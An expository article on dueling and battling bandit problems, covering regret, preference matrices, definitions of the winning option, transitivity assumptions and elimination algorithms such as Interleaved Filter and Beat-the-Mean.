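# Dueling and Battling Bandits: Learning Preferences When Only the Winner Is Observed

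## Learning from winners instead of scores

In a dueling bandit problem, a program repeatedly picks two options from a fixed collection, shows them to a person or some other judge, and learns only which one won, not a score or the margin of victory. It has to find the best option over many rounds, and every round in which it shows worse options counts against it. In the battling bandit problem, a later generalisation, the program shows a larger set and again learns only the single winner. Both problems belong to machine learning theory and modify an older problem in which every choice receives a score.

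### The ordinary bandit

The older problem is the multi-armed bandit, named after a gambler facing a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look alike but pay out differently. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) defines it with K options, called arms, and T rounds. In each round the learner picks one option and receives a reward between 0 and 1, drawn from that option's fixed distribution, which the learner does not know. A standard example is a news site that chooses a headline for each visitor and receives a reward of 1 if the visitor clicks. The site never finds out whether the same visitor would have clicked on a different headline.

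This produces a conflict between exploring and exploiting. A learner that always plays the option with the best record may have abandoned a better one after a few unlucky draws, while one that keeps sampling everything wastes rounds on options it has good reason to think are poor. Regret measures how well a learner handles this conflict. It is the total reward expected from playing the best option in all T rounds, minus the total expected from the options the learner played. If the best option has mean reward μ* and option a has mean μ(a), each round spent on a adds the gap Δ = μ* − μ(a) to the regret.

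A learner that never improves has regret proportional to T. Trying every option a fixed number of times and then committing to the one that did best reduces this to roughly T^(2/3). Learners that adjust their exploration to the results do much better, and the best-known method uses upper confidence bounds. For each option, the learner adds a confidence radius, √(2 log T / n), to the average reward so far, where n is the number of times it has played that option. It then plays the option with the highest sum, which can be high because the option has done well or because the learner has rarely tried it.

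This works because, with high probability, every true mean lies within one radius of its observed average. Then the best option's bound is at least μ*, and so is the bound of whichever option the learner picks. The true mean of that option lies at most two radii below its bound, so its gap is at most 2√(2 log T / n). Rearranging gives n ≤ 8 log T / Δ², which limits how often the learner can pick an inferior option. Multiplying by the gap shows that each inferior option contributes at most about 8 log T / Δ to the regret. This is called logarithmic regret, so going from a thousand rounds to a million only doubles the bound. Slivkins notes that no algorithm can improve on this form by more than a constant factor.

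Thompson sampling, which W. R. Thompson proposed in 1933, achieves the same result by randomising. The learner plays each option with the probability that it is the best, given the results so far. To do this, it keeps a probability distribution over each option's mean reward, draws one value from each, and plays the option with the highest draw. An option with few trials has a wide distribution, so it sometimes produces the highest draw and is played again. The method worked well in experiments long before anyone could explain why. *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2011) gave the first proof that the method's expected regret is logarithmic.

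Both methods need a reward for the option played. Without one, neither can run as it stands.

### Search engines and the missing score

The first researchers to remove the reward from the bandit problem were working on search. A search engine orders documents by a retrieval function, a rule that scores each document against the query, and its operator wants the rule that serves users best. Yue and Joachims (2009), in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, start from the difficulty of measuring how well a rule serves users. Hand-made relevance judgments are expensive and ignore who is searching and why. Clicks are easy to collect, but users tend to click on results near the top whether or not they are relevant, so a click count partly measures position. On the live search engine of a scientific preprint archive, none of eight absolute usage measures,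 including the number of clicks and the rate of abandoned searches, reliably tracked ranking quality at the sample sizes tested.

Comparisons worked better on the same search engine. They used interleaving, which merges two rankings into one list and uses clicks to choose between them. In the team-draft version, as *Learning from User Interactions with Rankings* (2020) describes it, one ranking is chosen at random to place its top document first. The other ranking then adds its highest document that is not yet on the list, and the process continues down the page. Each click counts for the ranking that supplied the document. Users still favour the top of the page, but both rankings have documents there, so the bias no longer favours either one much. The operator learns which ranking users preferred, but not how good either was.

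Yue and Joachims turned this into a learning problem over a continuous space of retrieval functions and named it the dueling bandits problem. In the same year, Yue, Broder and colleagues studied the version with K separate options in *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, and this version became the standard one. Their example is a newly installed intranet search product with K built-in retrieval functions. Employees' clicks on interleaved lists have to show which function best suits the company's documents, and employees get some bad results until then.

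Interleaving is still in use, but its results don't always match those of A/B tests, which split users into two groups, give each group one version, and compare an absolute measure. *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* (2025) compares 29 interleaving experiments with A/B tests of the same changes, using bookings as the A/B measure. Interleaving was about 50 times faster and agreed with the A/B test on the direction of the effect 82 percent of the time. In one type of case, where a ranker optimises the result page as a set, interleaving showed a significant loss and the A/B test showed no effect. Under the definition in *Learning from User Interactions with Rankings*, no interleaving method is unbiased, although the error may be small enough to accept. Dueling bandit theory mostly ignores this problem and treats each duel as a noisy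 but unbiased draw. If the comparison itself favours the wrong option, running more duels only increases the learner's confidence in the wrong answer.

### The preference matrix

In each round of a dueling bandit problem, the learner picks two options, i and j, and sees which one wins. Option i wins with probability P(i,j), which stays the same from round to round and does not depend on earlier outcomes. For K options, these probabilities form a K × K table called the preference matrix, which the learner does not know. Since one of the two must win, P(i,j) + P(j,i) = 1, and every diagonal entry is 1/2. Ties need no special treatment because giving each option half a point is the same, on average, as tossing a coin for the winner (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018, *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*).

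The gap between i and j is P(i,j) − 1/2. It plays the same role as the difference in mean rewards in the ordinary bandit. Two options with a gap near zero are hard to tell apart, and if the gap is exactly zero, no finite number of duels can distinguish them.

The table could in principle hold almost any numbers. The Bradley–Terry model gives it a simple structure. Every option has a positive weight, and i beats j with probability

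P(i,j) = w(i) / (w(i) + w(j)).

Take four options A, B, C and D with weights 6, 4, 3 and 2. A beats B with probability 6/10, C with probability 6/9, and D with probability 6/8. The full table, with the row option's chance of beating the column option, looks like this:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (weight 6) | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| B (weight 4) | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
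| C (weight 3) | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| D (weight 2) | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Weights of 60, 40, 30 and 20 would give the same table, so duels can show only how good the options are relative to each other, not whether all four are excellent or dreadful. This is easier to see with the logarithms of the weights, because the probability that one option beats another depends only on the difference x between their logarithms, through the logistic curve 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Yue and Joachims use the same curve as their standard example of a link between hidden value and observed preference.

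Bradley–Terry is a strong assumption because it forces the options into a single consistent order, which rules out cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Many dueling bandit algorithms assume much less.

### A loss the learner never sees

Suppose the learner shows B and D. Its regret is usually defined as the average of A's gaps over the two options shown, or (0.10 + 0.25)/2 = 0.175. The learner sees only whether B or D won, which gives it information about how those two compare, but its regret depends on A, which was not in the duel. In *Advancements in Dueling Bandits*, Sui, Zoghi and colleagues identify this as a major difference from the ordinary bandit, where the learner observes the same reward it collects.

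Problems of this kind are called partial monitoring problems. In a partial monitoring game, the learner's action and the state of the environment determine a loss and a feedback signal, and the learner sees only the signal. Gajane and Urvoy (2015), in *Utility-based Dueling Bandits as a Partial Monitoring Game*, write the dueling bandit in this form. In each round every option has a hidden value, which in the simplest case is 0 or 1. The learner's gain is the average value of the two options it shows, and the signal is a win, a loss or a tie. Every duel ends in a tie both when all the values are 0 and when they are all 1, but the gain is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, so the learner cannot recover the gain from the signals.

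Hiding the scores does not change how regret grows over time. Regret depends only on differences between gains. Showing i with k instead of j with k changes the gain by half the difference between the values of i and j, and a duel between i and j reveals that difference when the values are 0 or 1. Gajane and Urvoy use this to place the dueling bandit in the standard classification of finite partial monitoring games. Apart from trivial games, which have no regret, these games have worst-case regret that grows like √T ("easy"), T^(2/3) ("hard") or T ("hopeless"), up to logarithmic factors. The dueling bandit is easy, like the ordinary bandit. When the preference matrix stays fixed, Yue and colleagues obtained regret that is logarithmic in T, which also matches the ordinary bandit.

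Observing only the winner changes what the learner gains from exploitation. The rules allow an option to duel itself, and dueling the best option, A, against itself adds no regret because A has no advantage over itself. The learner also gains no information, since it already knew the winning probability was 1/2. Busa-Fekete and colleagues describe this move as giving up on further information and committing fully to one option. *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit* (2026) still allows self-comparisons and treats them as uninformative. In an ordinary bandit, playing the best option adds no regret and also improves the estimate of its reward. In a dueling bandit, every informative duel includes an option other than A and therefore adds regret. The smallest such regret in the example is 0.05, from dueling A against B.

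The table has K² entries. The learner knows the diagonal, and each entry below it is determined by one above, which leaves K(K − 1)/2 unknown probabilities, or 6 for four options and 4,950 for a hundred. The regret depends only on the best option's row, which has K − 1 unknown entries, but the learner does not know which row that is. General-purpose partial monitoring algorithms handle this badly because they treat each pair as a separate action. According to Gajane and Urvoy, such algorithms guarantee at best a regret of order K√T, while an algorithm designed for duels can guarantee order √(KT), which is smaller by a factor of ten when there are a hundred options.

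### How many duels settle a question

The learner estimates P(i,j) with the empirical win rate, the fraction of the n duels between i and j that i won. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, the probability that this estimate is off by c or more is at most 2·exp(−2nc²). Setting that bound to 5 percent and solving for c gives c ≈ 1.36/√n. The range within c of the win rate is a confidence interval, and the learner can declare that i beats j once the whole interval lies above one half.

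In 100 duels against D, A typically wins 75. The interval is then 0.75 ± 0.14, which excludes one half, so the learner can conclude that A is better. Against B, A typically wins 60 of 100, and 0.60 ± 0.14 still includes one half. For a typical record, the interval excludes one half once its half-width c shrinks to the gap between A's win rate and one half. This takes about 1.84/gap² duels, or roughly 30 against D and 185 against B, where the gap is two and a half times smaller. An unlucky record takes longer, and being nearly certain of a verdict within a planned number of duels can require up to four times as many.

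A learner that runs for thousands of rounds cannot accept a 5 percent chance of error on every pair, because one wrong verdict against the best option can leave it choosing worse options in all the remaining rounds. Yue and colleagues therefore set the permitted error probability δ to 1/(TK²), which keeps the sum over all pairs below 1/T. Their interval has half-width √(log(1/δ)/n). With T = 10,000 and four options, this is about 3.46/√n, and the typical counts rise to around 190 duels for A against D and 1,200 for A against B. Extending the run to a million rounds raises the count for A against B only to about 1,660. Yue and colleagues show that, in general, the number of duels needed is of order log(TK)/gap² with high probability.

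Hoeffding's inequality requires a fixed n, but the learner decides how often to repeat a duel by looking at the results, so n is random. Busa-Fekete and colleagues warn that the win rate may be biased for this reason. The usual fix is to require that the interval hold for every possible n at once. Slivkins does this for the ordinary bandit by keeping the probability of each single failure to at most 2/T⁴, so that the sum over all options and all possible counts is at most 2/T². This makes the constant in front of the logarithm larger.

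The duel counts also show where the regret comes from. Each duel between A and D adds 0.125, so 190 of them add about 24. A duel between A and B adds only 0.05, but 1,200 of them add 60. The near-best option adds little regret per duel but takes so many duels to rule out that its total is higher, which is the same 1/Δ pattern as in the ordinary bandit. Unnecessary duels can add even more. B and C have a gap of just 0.07, so by the same standard it would take about 2,350 duels to separate them, at 0.13 each, for a total regret of over 300, and the learner would gain no information about A.

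## What counts as the best option and how regret is measured

Option A was the obvious target in the running example because the Bradley–Terry weights rank the four options. An ordinary bandit always has such a ranking, since its mean rewards are numbers, but pairwise preferences may not produce one. Suppose a third of users rank three options X, Y, Z, another third rank them Y, Z, X, and the rest rank them Z, X, Y. Each user is consistent, yet two thirds prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer Y to Z, and two thirds prefer Z to X. Whichever option the learner settles on, most users would prefer one particular alternative.

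Voting theorists studied this problem long before bandit researchers did, and dueling bandit papers take several of their definitions of "best" from voting theory.

### Four definitions of the winner

A Condorcet winner beats every other option with probability above one half. There is never more than one, and there may be none. A Copeland winner beats the largest number of other options. At least one always exists, though several may tie. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is also the only Copeland winner.

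A Borda winner has the highest Borda score, which is the average probability of beating an opponent drawn at random from the other options. At least one always exists, but it need not be the Condorcet winner. For example, suppose X beats Y and Z with probability 0.51 each, and Y beats Z with probability 0.90. X is the Condorcet winner, with a Borda score of 0.51. Y's score is (0.49 + 0.90)/2 = 0.695, so Y is the Borda winner even though it loses to X slightly more often than it wins.

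In a second example, X beats Y with probability 0.6, Y beats Z with 0.7, and Z beats X with 0.8. No option beats both of the others, so there is no Condorcet winner. All three tie as Copeland winners with one win each. Y and Z tie as Borda winners with scores of 0.55, ahead of X at 0.40.

Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, proposed a fourth definition, the von Neumann winner, which allows the learner to randomise. It is a mixture of options that has at least an even chance against each individual option. In the second example, let the mixture play X, Y and Z with probabilities x, y and z. Against X, it loses 0.1 when it plays Y and gains 0.3 when it plays Z, so it breaks even if y = 3z. Against Y, it gains 0.1 with X and loses 0.2 with Z, so it breaks even if x = 2z. Since the probabilities add up to 1, x = 1/3, y = 1/2 and z = 1/6. This mixture also breaks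 even against Z, because 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.2 × 1/2.

A von Neumann winner, a mixture of options that is at least even against every option, always exists. Dudík and colleagues treat the preference matrix as a game in which two players each choose an option, and one player gains the preference gap between the two options while the other loses it. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, each player has a mixture that guarantees the value of the game. The game is symmetric, so its value is zero, and a mixture that guarantees zero is a von Neumann winner. When a Condorcet winner exists, the only von Neumann winner is the mixture that always chooses it.

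### The case for each

In *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem*, Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2013) defend the Condorcet winner because they think the system should adapt to its users. They argue that because users prefer the Condorcet winner to the Borda winner, it does not matter how the two fare against other options. They add that the Borda winner needs no special theory, because a learner can duel an option against a random opponent and treat the result as an ordinary reward.

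In *Sparse Dueling Bandits*, Jamieson, Katariya and colleagues (2015) argue for the Borda winner instead, using an example much like the first one above. One T-shirt design beats every other with probability 0.51, while a second loses narrowly to the first and beats all the rest with certainty. They think the second, which is the Borda winner, should obviously win. They also point out that the Borda winner is less sensitive to estimation error. By the rule of thumb from the previous section, it takes around 18,400 duels to tell a winning probability of 0.51 from one half, and until then the learner can't be confident that the first design is the Condorcet winner.

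However, the Borda winner depends on which other options are in the collection. Removing Z from the first example makes X the Borda winner, even though no user has changed their mind about X and Y.

In *Copeland Dueling Bandits*, Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues (2015) consider it unacceptable for a learner to risk never reaching a decision when each comparison is a costly live experiment. They choose the Copeland winner, which always exists, as a natural and simple extension of the Condorcet winner. However, the Copeland winner ignores margins, so a win with probability 0.51 counts as much as one with probability 0.99.

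Dudík and colleagues object to both the Copeland and the Borda winner because copies of an option can change the result. Adding an exact duplicate of X to the second example makes Z the sole Copeland winner, because Z now beats two options instead of one. Z's Borda score rises to 0.63, against 0.50 for Y, so it is also the sole Borda winner. The von Neumann winner changes only in that X's one-third probability is split between the two copies. Duplicates are a practical concern when the options are decision rules from a large family, since many rules may behave identically.

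They also object that a Copeland winner can lose to an option that is not a Copeland winner. This happens in real ranker data. *MergeDTS* (2018) includes a test set with two Copeland winners that each beat 30 other rankers, and one of them loses to a ranker outside the pair.

The von Neumann winner can exclude an option that is both the Copeland and the Borda winner. Dudík and colleagues construct a five-option matrix in which this happens to the fourth option, and the von Neumann winner is an even mixture of the first three. An operator who wants to install one retrieval function may also have little use for a mixture. Researchers have not settled on one definition. For example, *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (Akash, Gajane and Singh, 2026) gives separate algorithms and guarantees for the Condorcet and Borda winners.

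### How often a Condorcet winner exists

The choice would matter less if there were nearly always a Condorcet winner. Zoghi and colleagues (2013) tested how often one exists using 64 rankers from a public search dataset, where each ranker orders documents by a single feature such as PageRank. They estimated the preference matrix from 4,000 interleaved comparisons per pair, with simulated clicks. At every subset size, more than 97 percent of the subsets of rankers had a Condorcet winner. Far fewer of the larger subsets had a complete order, because any cycle rules out a complete order, but a subset can still have a Condorcet winner if the cycle is among the other rankers.

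The 2015 results from Zoghi and colleagues are less favourable and depend on how the simulated users behave. They compared 136 single-feature rankers from a Microsoft dataset, with 400,000 comparisons per pair. The full set has a Condorcet winner if users examine every document carefully or are looking for one particular page, but not if they are reading up on a broad topic and keep going after a good result. With this last kind of user, the share of random subsets that have a Condorcet winner falls rapidly as the subsets grow. Zoghi and colleagues suspect that these users see more of each list and so expose more cycles. Dudík and colleagues replicated the decline and consider this kind of user more realistic than one who examines every document.

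Jamieson and colleagues also found no Condorcet winner in their data from the Microsoft collection. But *Active Evaluation* (2022), which compares systems that generate text, found one in every dataset it examined. Most of the evidence against Condorcet winners therefore comes from one collection, with simulated clicks and rankers much cruder than those a search company would test. This evidence shows that an algorithm can't simply assume that a Condorcet winner exists, but it doesn't establish how often a real deployment would lack one.

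When there is no Condorcet winner, the cycle at the top tends to be small. *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits* (2016) uses a set of 16 of the Microsoft rankers in which three each beat 14 of the other 15, so those three must beat each other in a cycle and all beat the other 13. In more than a million matrices that Dudík and colleagues sampled from the same collection, the von Neumann winner never mixed more than five options and usually consisted of one or three.

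The definitions disagree more often than these small cycles might suggest. In the matrices that Zoghi and colleagues sampled, the Copeland and von Neumann winners overlapped in 99.94 percent of cases, counting every option that the von Neumann winner plays with positive probability. The Copeland and Borda winners overlapped in only 51 percent. For these rankers, at least, choosing Borda over Copeland often changes which option counts as best.

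### Versions of regret

The average-gap regret used so far takes the Condorcet winner as the best option. It suits interleaving, where both options contribute to what the user sees. Weak regret counts only the smaller of the two gaps, which suits a user who sees both options and keeps the better one.

The term "strong regret" needs care because it has two meanings. Yue and colleagues introduced it in 2009 for the sum of the two gaps. Busa-Fekete and colleagues, in the survey whose journal version appeared in 2021, use it for the larger gap. For a duel between B and C in the running example, where A's gaps are 0.100 and 0.167, the four versions give:

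| Version of regret | Calculation | B against C |
|---|---|---|
| Average | (0.100 + 0.167)/2 | 0.133 |
| Weak | smaller of 0.100 and 0.167 | 0.100 |
| Strong, as the sum | 0.100 + 0.167 | 0.267 |
| Strong, as the maximum | larger of 0.100 and 0.167 | 0.167 |

The sum is always twice the average, and the maximum lies between the two. A guarantee for one of these three therefore holds for the others up to a factor of two, but that factor matters when comparing regret curves from different papers. Yue and Joachims (2011) had already switched to the average in *Beat the Mean Bandit*.

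Weak regret can be zero when the other three are not. A duel between A and D has an average regret of 0.125 and a weak regret of zero. A learner that keeps A in every duel can test the other options indefinitely without adding any weak regret, whereas every informative duel adds some average regret. Busa-Fekete and colleagues think the distinction makes little difference when the number of rounds is known in advance, since most algorithms try to identify the best option as quickly as possible under either version. This reasoning applies to existing algorithms and doesn't rule out others designed specifically for weak regret.

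Without a Condorcet winner, these formulas can give negative regret. If the learner treated X as the best option in the second example, dueling Z against itself would have a regret of −0.3, because Z beats X. Each of the other winners therefore has its own definition of regret. For the Borda winner, each option's shortfall from the highest Borda score replaces its gap. For the Copeland winner, Zoghi and colleagues use the share of other options that each option beats, and add the two dueling options' shortfalls from the highest share. In the running example, A beats all three other options, B beats two and C beats one, so a duel between B and C has a Copeland regret of 1/3 + 2/3 = 1, however narrowly A beats the others.

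There are two ways to measure regret for the von Neumann winner, and they can give completely different results. Dudík and colleagues compare the options shown with whichever single option would have done best against them over the whole run. If the learner shows only X in the second example, Z would have done best, and the regret is 0.3 per round. If it shows only Y, the safest single choice, X would have done best, and the regret is still 0.1 per round. The learner must vary what it shows to keep regret from growing in proportion to T. *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments* (2018) instead measures how each option does against the von Neumann mixture. X, Y and Z all break even against that mixture, so showing X forever would have no regret, although Z beats X 80 percent of the time.

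### Assumptions about the preference matrix

Most algorithms assume some regularity in the preference matrix. In the table, i ranks above j and j ranks above k, and "gap" means the higher option's advantage over the lower one. The first five assumptions are listed from strongest to weakest. The triangle inequality is a separate condition that authors often add to one of them.

| Assumption | Requirement |
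|---|---|
| Utilities with a link function | P(i,j) is an increasing function of the difference between two hidden values |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | gap(i,k) is at least as large as both gap(i,j) and gap(j,k) |
| Relaxed stochastic transitivity | γ × gap(i,k) is at least as large as both, for some γ ≥ 1 |
| Total order | gap(i,k) is positive |
| Condorcet winner | one option has a positive gap over every other |
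| Stochastic triangle inequality | gap(i,k) is at most gap(i,j) + gap(j,k) |

With utilities and a known link function, the learner needs to estimate only K hidden values instead of K(K − 1)/2 probabilities, and a duel between two options also provides information about how each would do against the rest. Bradley–Terry is one such model. Another gives each option a normally distributed value and lets the higher draw win. Yue and colleagues note that both satisfy strong transitivity and the triangle inequality. In the running example, A's gap over B is 0.10 and B's gap over D is 0.17, so the two conditions require A's gap over D to be between 0.17 and 0.27, and it is 0.25.

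Under strong transitivity, the best option's smallest gap is its gap over the runner-up, so the number of duels needed to separate those two is enough to separate the best option from any other. The Condorcet winner is also the Borda winner, because the best option does better than any rival against every opponent they share. The first example violates strong transitivity badly, since X's gap over Z is 0.01 and Y's is 0.40.

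The triangle inequality limits the regret from comparing two inferior options. Suppose the learner duels its current favourite, j, against a much worse option, k. The best option's gap over k is at most its gap over j plus j's gap over k. If j's gap over k is large, each duel adds a lot of regret, but the learner needs few duels to eliminate k. Yue and colleagues use this to prove the same bound, up to constant factors, for weak regret and for the sum of the gaps. The inequality can also reduce the number of duels needed to rank all the options. Busa-Fekete and colleagues describe results by Falahatgar and co-authors in which an approximate ranking can require on the order of K² duels under strong transitivity alone, but only slightly more than K log K when the triangle inequality also holds.

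Yue and Joachims introduced the relaxed form of transitivity because real users violated the strong form. They ran interleaving experiments with six retrieval functions on the search engine of a scientific preprint archive. The functions formed a total order, but the best one had a gap of 0.04 over the fourth, while the second-best had a gap of 0.06 over it, so γ had to be at least 1.5. Their estimates also violate the triangle inequality, although they write that it held. The best function's gap over the fifth was 0.11, which is more than the sum of its gap over the third (0.05) and the third's gap over the fifth (0.01).

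For any finite set of options with a strict order, some γ is large enough to satisfy the relaxed assumption, so the assumption is useful only when γ is small. The regret guarantee in *Beat the Mean Bandit* grows with the seventh power of γ, which is a factor of about 17 at γ = 1.5. Yue and Joachims expected γ to be close to 1 in practice, but in their 2013 experiments Zoghi and colleagues found values of 4.85, 11.6 and 47.3 for sets of 16, 32 and 64 rankers. Even the smallest of these, raised to the seventh power, is about 63,000, which makes the guarantee too loose to be useful to an operator.

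A total order rules out cycles even without any condition on the size of the gaps, so the learner can run a knockout tournament and discard the loser of each match, provided it repeats the duels often enough to trust the result. If the learner assumes only that a Condorcet winner exists, it can still rule out any option that reliably loses to at least one other, but the options it has ruled out may form cycles among themselves. *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem* (2015) proves that the lowest achievable regret, as T grows, is the same under either assumption.

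## Eliminating losing options until one remains

The earliest algorithms for the K-option problem have two phases. The learner first eliminates options until one remains, then duels that option against itself for the rest of the T rounds. If the remaining option is the best one, the second phase adds no regret, so the total regret depends on how the learner compares and eliminates options in the first phase.

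### Interleaved Filter

Yue and colleagues proposed the first of these algorithms, the Interleaved Filter. They assume strong transitivity and the triangle inequality, and the learner must know T in advance. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Pick a random option as the candidate.
2. Duel the candidate once against each remaining option, update the win rates and confidence intervals, and repeat.
3. Remove any option that the candidate clearly beats, meaning that the whole confidence interval lies on the candidate's side of one half.
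4. If some option clearly beats the candidate, remove the candidate, put the victor in its place, discard the old records and go back to step 2.
5. Stop when only the candidate is left.

Suppose the running example starts with C as the candidate and T = 10,000. A typically needs about 430 duels to clearly beat C. By then C has also dueled B and D about 430 times each, without a clear result against either. A becomes the candidate, eliminates D after about 190 duels and B after about 1,200, and then duels itself for the remaining 7,300 rounds.

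Taking the opponents in turn prevents a close match between two inferior options from running for long. On its own, the match between B and C would take about 2,350 duels, but here it stops after 430 because A is in the same rotation and beats C first.

An improved version adds pruning. When a candidate loses its place, the learner also removes every option that has lost more than half of its duels against that candidate, even if the result is not yet clear. In the example, D typically wins only 40 percent of its duels against C, so the learner removes it along with C, and A never has to duel it. Strong transitivity makes this safe. If D were better than A, it would beat C at least as often as A does. But the learner has seen A beat C by a clear margin and D lose to C more often than not, so the two records together would have to be badly misleading for D to be better. Yue and colleagues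 show that the probability of this is at most δ, the error level for a single match.

With δ set to 1/(TK²), the probability of any mistake is at most 1/T. Mistakes add regret of order T at most, so they add only a constant to the expected regret.

The regret bound combines the length of each match with the number of matches. If the best option has gap Δ(j) over the current candidate j, it typically replaces j within about log(TK)/Δ(j)² duels, so no other match with j lasts longer than that. By the triangle inequality, each such match adds regret of order at most log T/Δ(j), which is at most log T/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap between the best option and any other.

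Yue and colleagues count matches in the worst case, where each option better than the candidate is equally likely to replace it. The learner then goes through about log K candidates, and without pruning it may play K matches with each. With pruning, each option worse than the candidate has at least an even chance of being removed whenever a candidate is replaced, which reduces the expected number of matches to order K. The expected regret is therefore of order (K/Δ) log T.

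No algorithm can improve on this order in the worst case. Suppose the best option has the same gap Δ over all the others, and the learner duels some inferior option j far fewer than log T/Δ² times. Its results would then look much the same if j were the best option, in which case it would be spending nearly all its rounds on worse ones. To avoid this, the learner has to duel each of the K − 1 inferior options on the order of log T/Δ² times. Each of these duels adds regret of at least order Δ, so the total is at least of the same order, (K/Δ) log T.

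The two bounds match only when the gaps are all similar. Suppose there are 100 options, with one nearly as good as the best and the other 98 much worse. The upper bound is then as large as if all 99 were nearly as good as the best. *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem* gives the exact constant for each preference matrix.

### Why a knockout tournament adds regret

Yue and colleagues explain why a knockout tournament, a natural alternative, can incur high regret. Researchers on noisy comparisons had designed efficient tournaments long before 2009, but they counted every comparison equally, whichever options it involved. Suppose three options are almost identical and the best option beats all of them nearly every time. A tournament that matches the three against each other needs about 1/gap² duels to separate them, where gap is the tiny difference between them.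 Each of those duels adds nearly the maximum regret, and the learner gains nothing from knowing which of the three is best.

The running example shows a milder version. If the tournament pairs A with D and B with C, the match between B and C alone adds a regret of about 313, and the typical total is about 397. The tournament's total averages about 305 over the three possible brackets, compared with about 213 for the Interleaved Filter with pruning over the four possible starting candidates. Moving B and C closer together would increase the tournament's regret without limit, but the Interleaved Filter would still end their match as soon as A won.

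### Beat-the-Mean

The Interleaved Filter relies heavily on strong transitivity. Suppose each option is most likely to lose to the option ranked just above it. The candidate then tends to lose to that option first, so the learner may go through a number of candidates proportional to K instead of log K, and its regret can grow with K² instead of K.

Yue and Joachims designed Beat-the-Mean to avoid this. The learner picks the remaining option with the fewest recorded duels, duels it against a randomly drawn remaining option, and records the result only for the option it picked. An option's win rate therefore estimates its average chance of beating the remaining options, as if it were dueling a single "mean" option. The learner removes the option with the lowest win rate once that rate is clearly below the highest. It also deletes all duels against the removed option from the other options'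 records, so that their win rates cover only the options that remain.

Beat-the-Mean requires only relaxed transitivity and the triangle inequality, and only for comparisons that involve the best option. Under these assumptions, the best option may not have the highest average win rate, just as a Condorcet winner may not be the Borda winner, but it survives as long as it never has the lowest. The triangle inequality ensures this on average, because it keeps the best option's expected win rate above that of the lowest-ranked remaining option by at least the gap between them.

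The method needs more duels as γ grows, where γ measures how far the preferences depart from strong transitivity. Yue and Joachims widen the confidence intervals by a factor of 3γ² to avoid eliminating the best option when an inferior one has a higher average. At γ = 1.5, the value from their search data, the intervals are 6.75 times as wide as those they use under strong transitivity, and narrowing them to the same width takes about 46 times as many duels. The regret bound is of order (γ⁷K/Δ) log T. The operator has to supply γ, which is hard to know before collecting the data, and the guarantee no longer applies if the true value is higher than the one supplied.

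Beat-the-Mean also has an advantage when strong transitivity holds, because its regret bound has the same order as the Interleaved Filter's but applies with high probability and not just on average. In simulations with up to 500 options, Yue and Joachims found that the average regret of both algorithms grew linearly with K. The Interleaved Filter's regret varied far more between runs because it depends on the first candidate. With γ = 1.3, only the Interleaved Filter's regret grew faster than linearly.

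### When every duel costs the same

Sometimes the learner only has to identify a good option at the end. For example, a company might pay testers a fixed fee per comparison before it launches a product. The tournament's main drawback then disappears, because a duel between two poor options costs no more than any other.

The learner's usual goal is to name, with probability at least 1 − δ, an option over which the best option's gap is at most ε. In the running example, A's gap over B is 0.10, so B is an acceptable answer if ε = 0.12. Because of this tolerance, the learner never has to distinguish between two options that are almost equally good.

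*Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons* (Falahatgar, Pichapati and colleagues, 2017) achieves this goal with a knockout tournament. In each round, the learner pairs the remaining options at random and keeps the winner of each match. A match ends when the result is clear or after a fixed number of comparisons. If it reaches that limit, the option with more wins advances.

The number of duels depends on how strict each round is. Falahatgar and colleagues let the best remaining option get worse by an amount proportional to ε/2^(i/3) in round i, with an error probability of δ/2^i. By the triangle inequality, the losses over all rounds add up to at most ε, and the error probabilities add up to at most δ. Later rounds have tighter tolerances, so a match in round i can take up to about 2^(2i/3)/ε² duels, ignoring the confidence term. But the number of matches halves every round,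 so the number of duels per round shrinks by a factor of about 2^(1/3). The total is of order (K/ε²) log(1/δ) duels, which no algorithm can improve by more than a constant factor.

This bound has no log K factor, even though a tournament with K options has K − 1 matches that could go wrong, because only the match involving the best remaining option matters in each round. Beat-the-Mean also has a version for this goal, but its bound includes the log K factor and grows with γ⁶, compared with γ² for the knockout tournament.

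Sequential elimination does not need the triangle inequality. The learner keeps a current favourite, tests it against each of the other options in turn, and replaces it only if the challenger is clearly better. Under strong transitivity, switching to a better option cannot increase the best option's gap over the favourite. So once the favourite is within ε of the best option, every later favourite is too, and losses do not accumulate across matches. In its basic form, the method needs all K − 1 tests to be reliable, which takes on the order of (K/ε²) log(K/δ) duels.

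According to *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit*, another 2017 paper by Falahatgar and co-authors shows that strong transitivity alone lets the learner succeed with a number of duels proportional to K. If the options have a total order but there is no condition on the gaps, the learner may need on the order of K² duels, because the options that reveal a poor choice can be few and hard to find.

### Identifying a Condorcet winner among cycles

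The learner may instead assume only that a Condorcet winner exists and have to name exactly that option. It can prove that an option is the Condorcet winner by showing that the option beats each of the others. An algorithm by Maiti and co-authors (2024) does this with about log(1/δ) times the sum of 1/gap² duels, where the gaps are the winner's gaps over the other options. This takes many duels if all the gaps are small.

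The learner can also identify the winner by showing that every other option loses to at least one option. An option that narrowly loses to the winner may lose heavily to a third option, and a heavy loss takes far fewer duels to confirm. Karnin used this idea in 2016, but searching for the heavy losses took at least on the order of K² duels.

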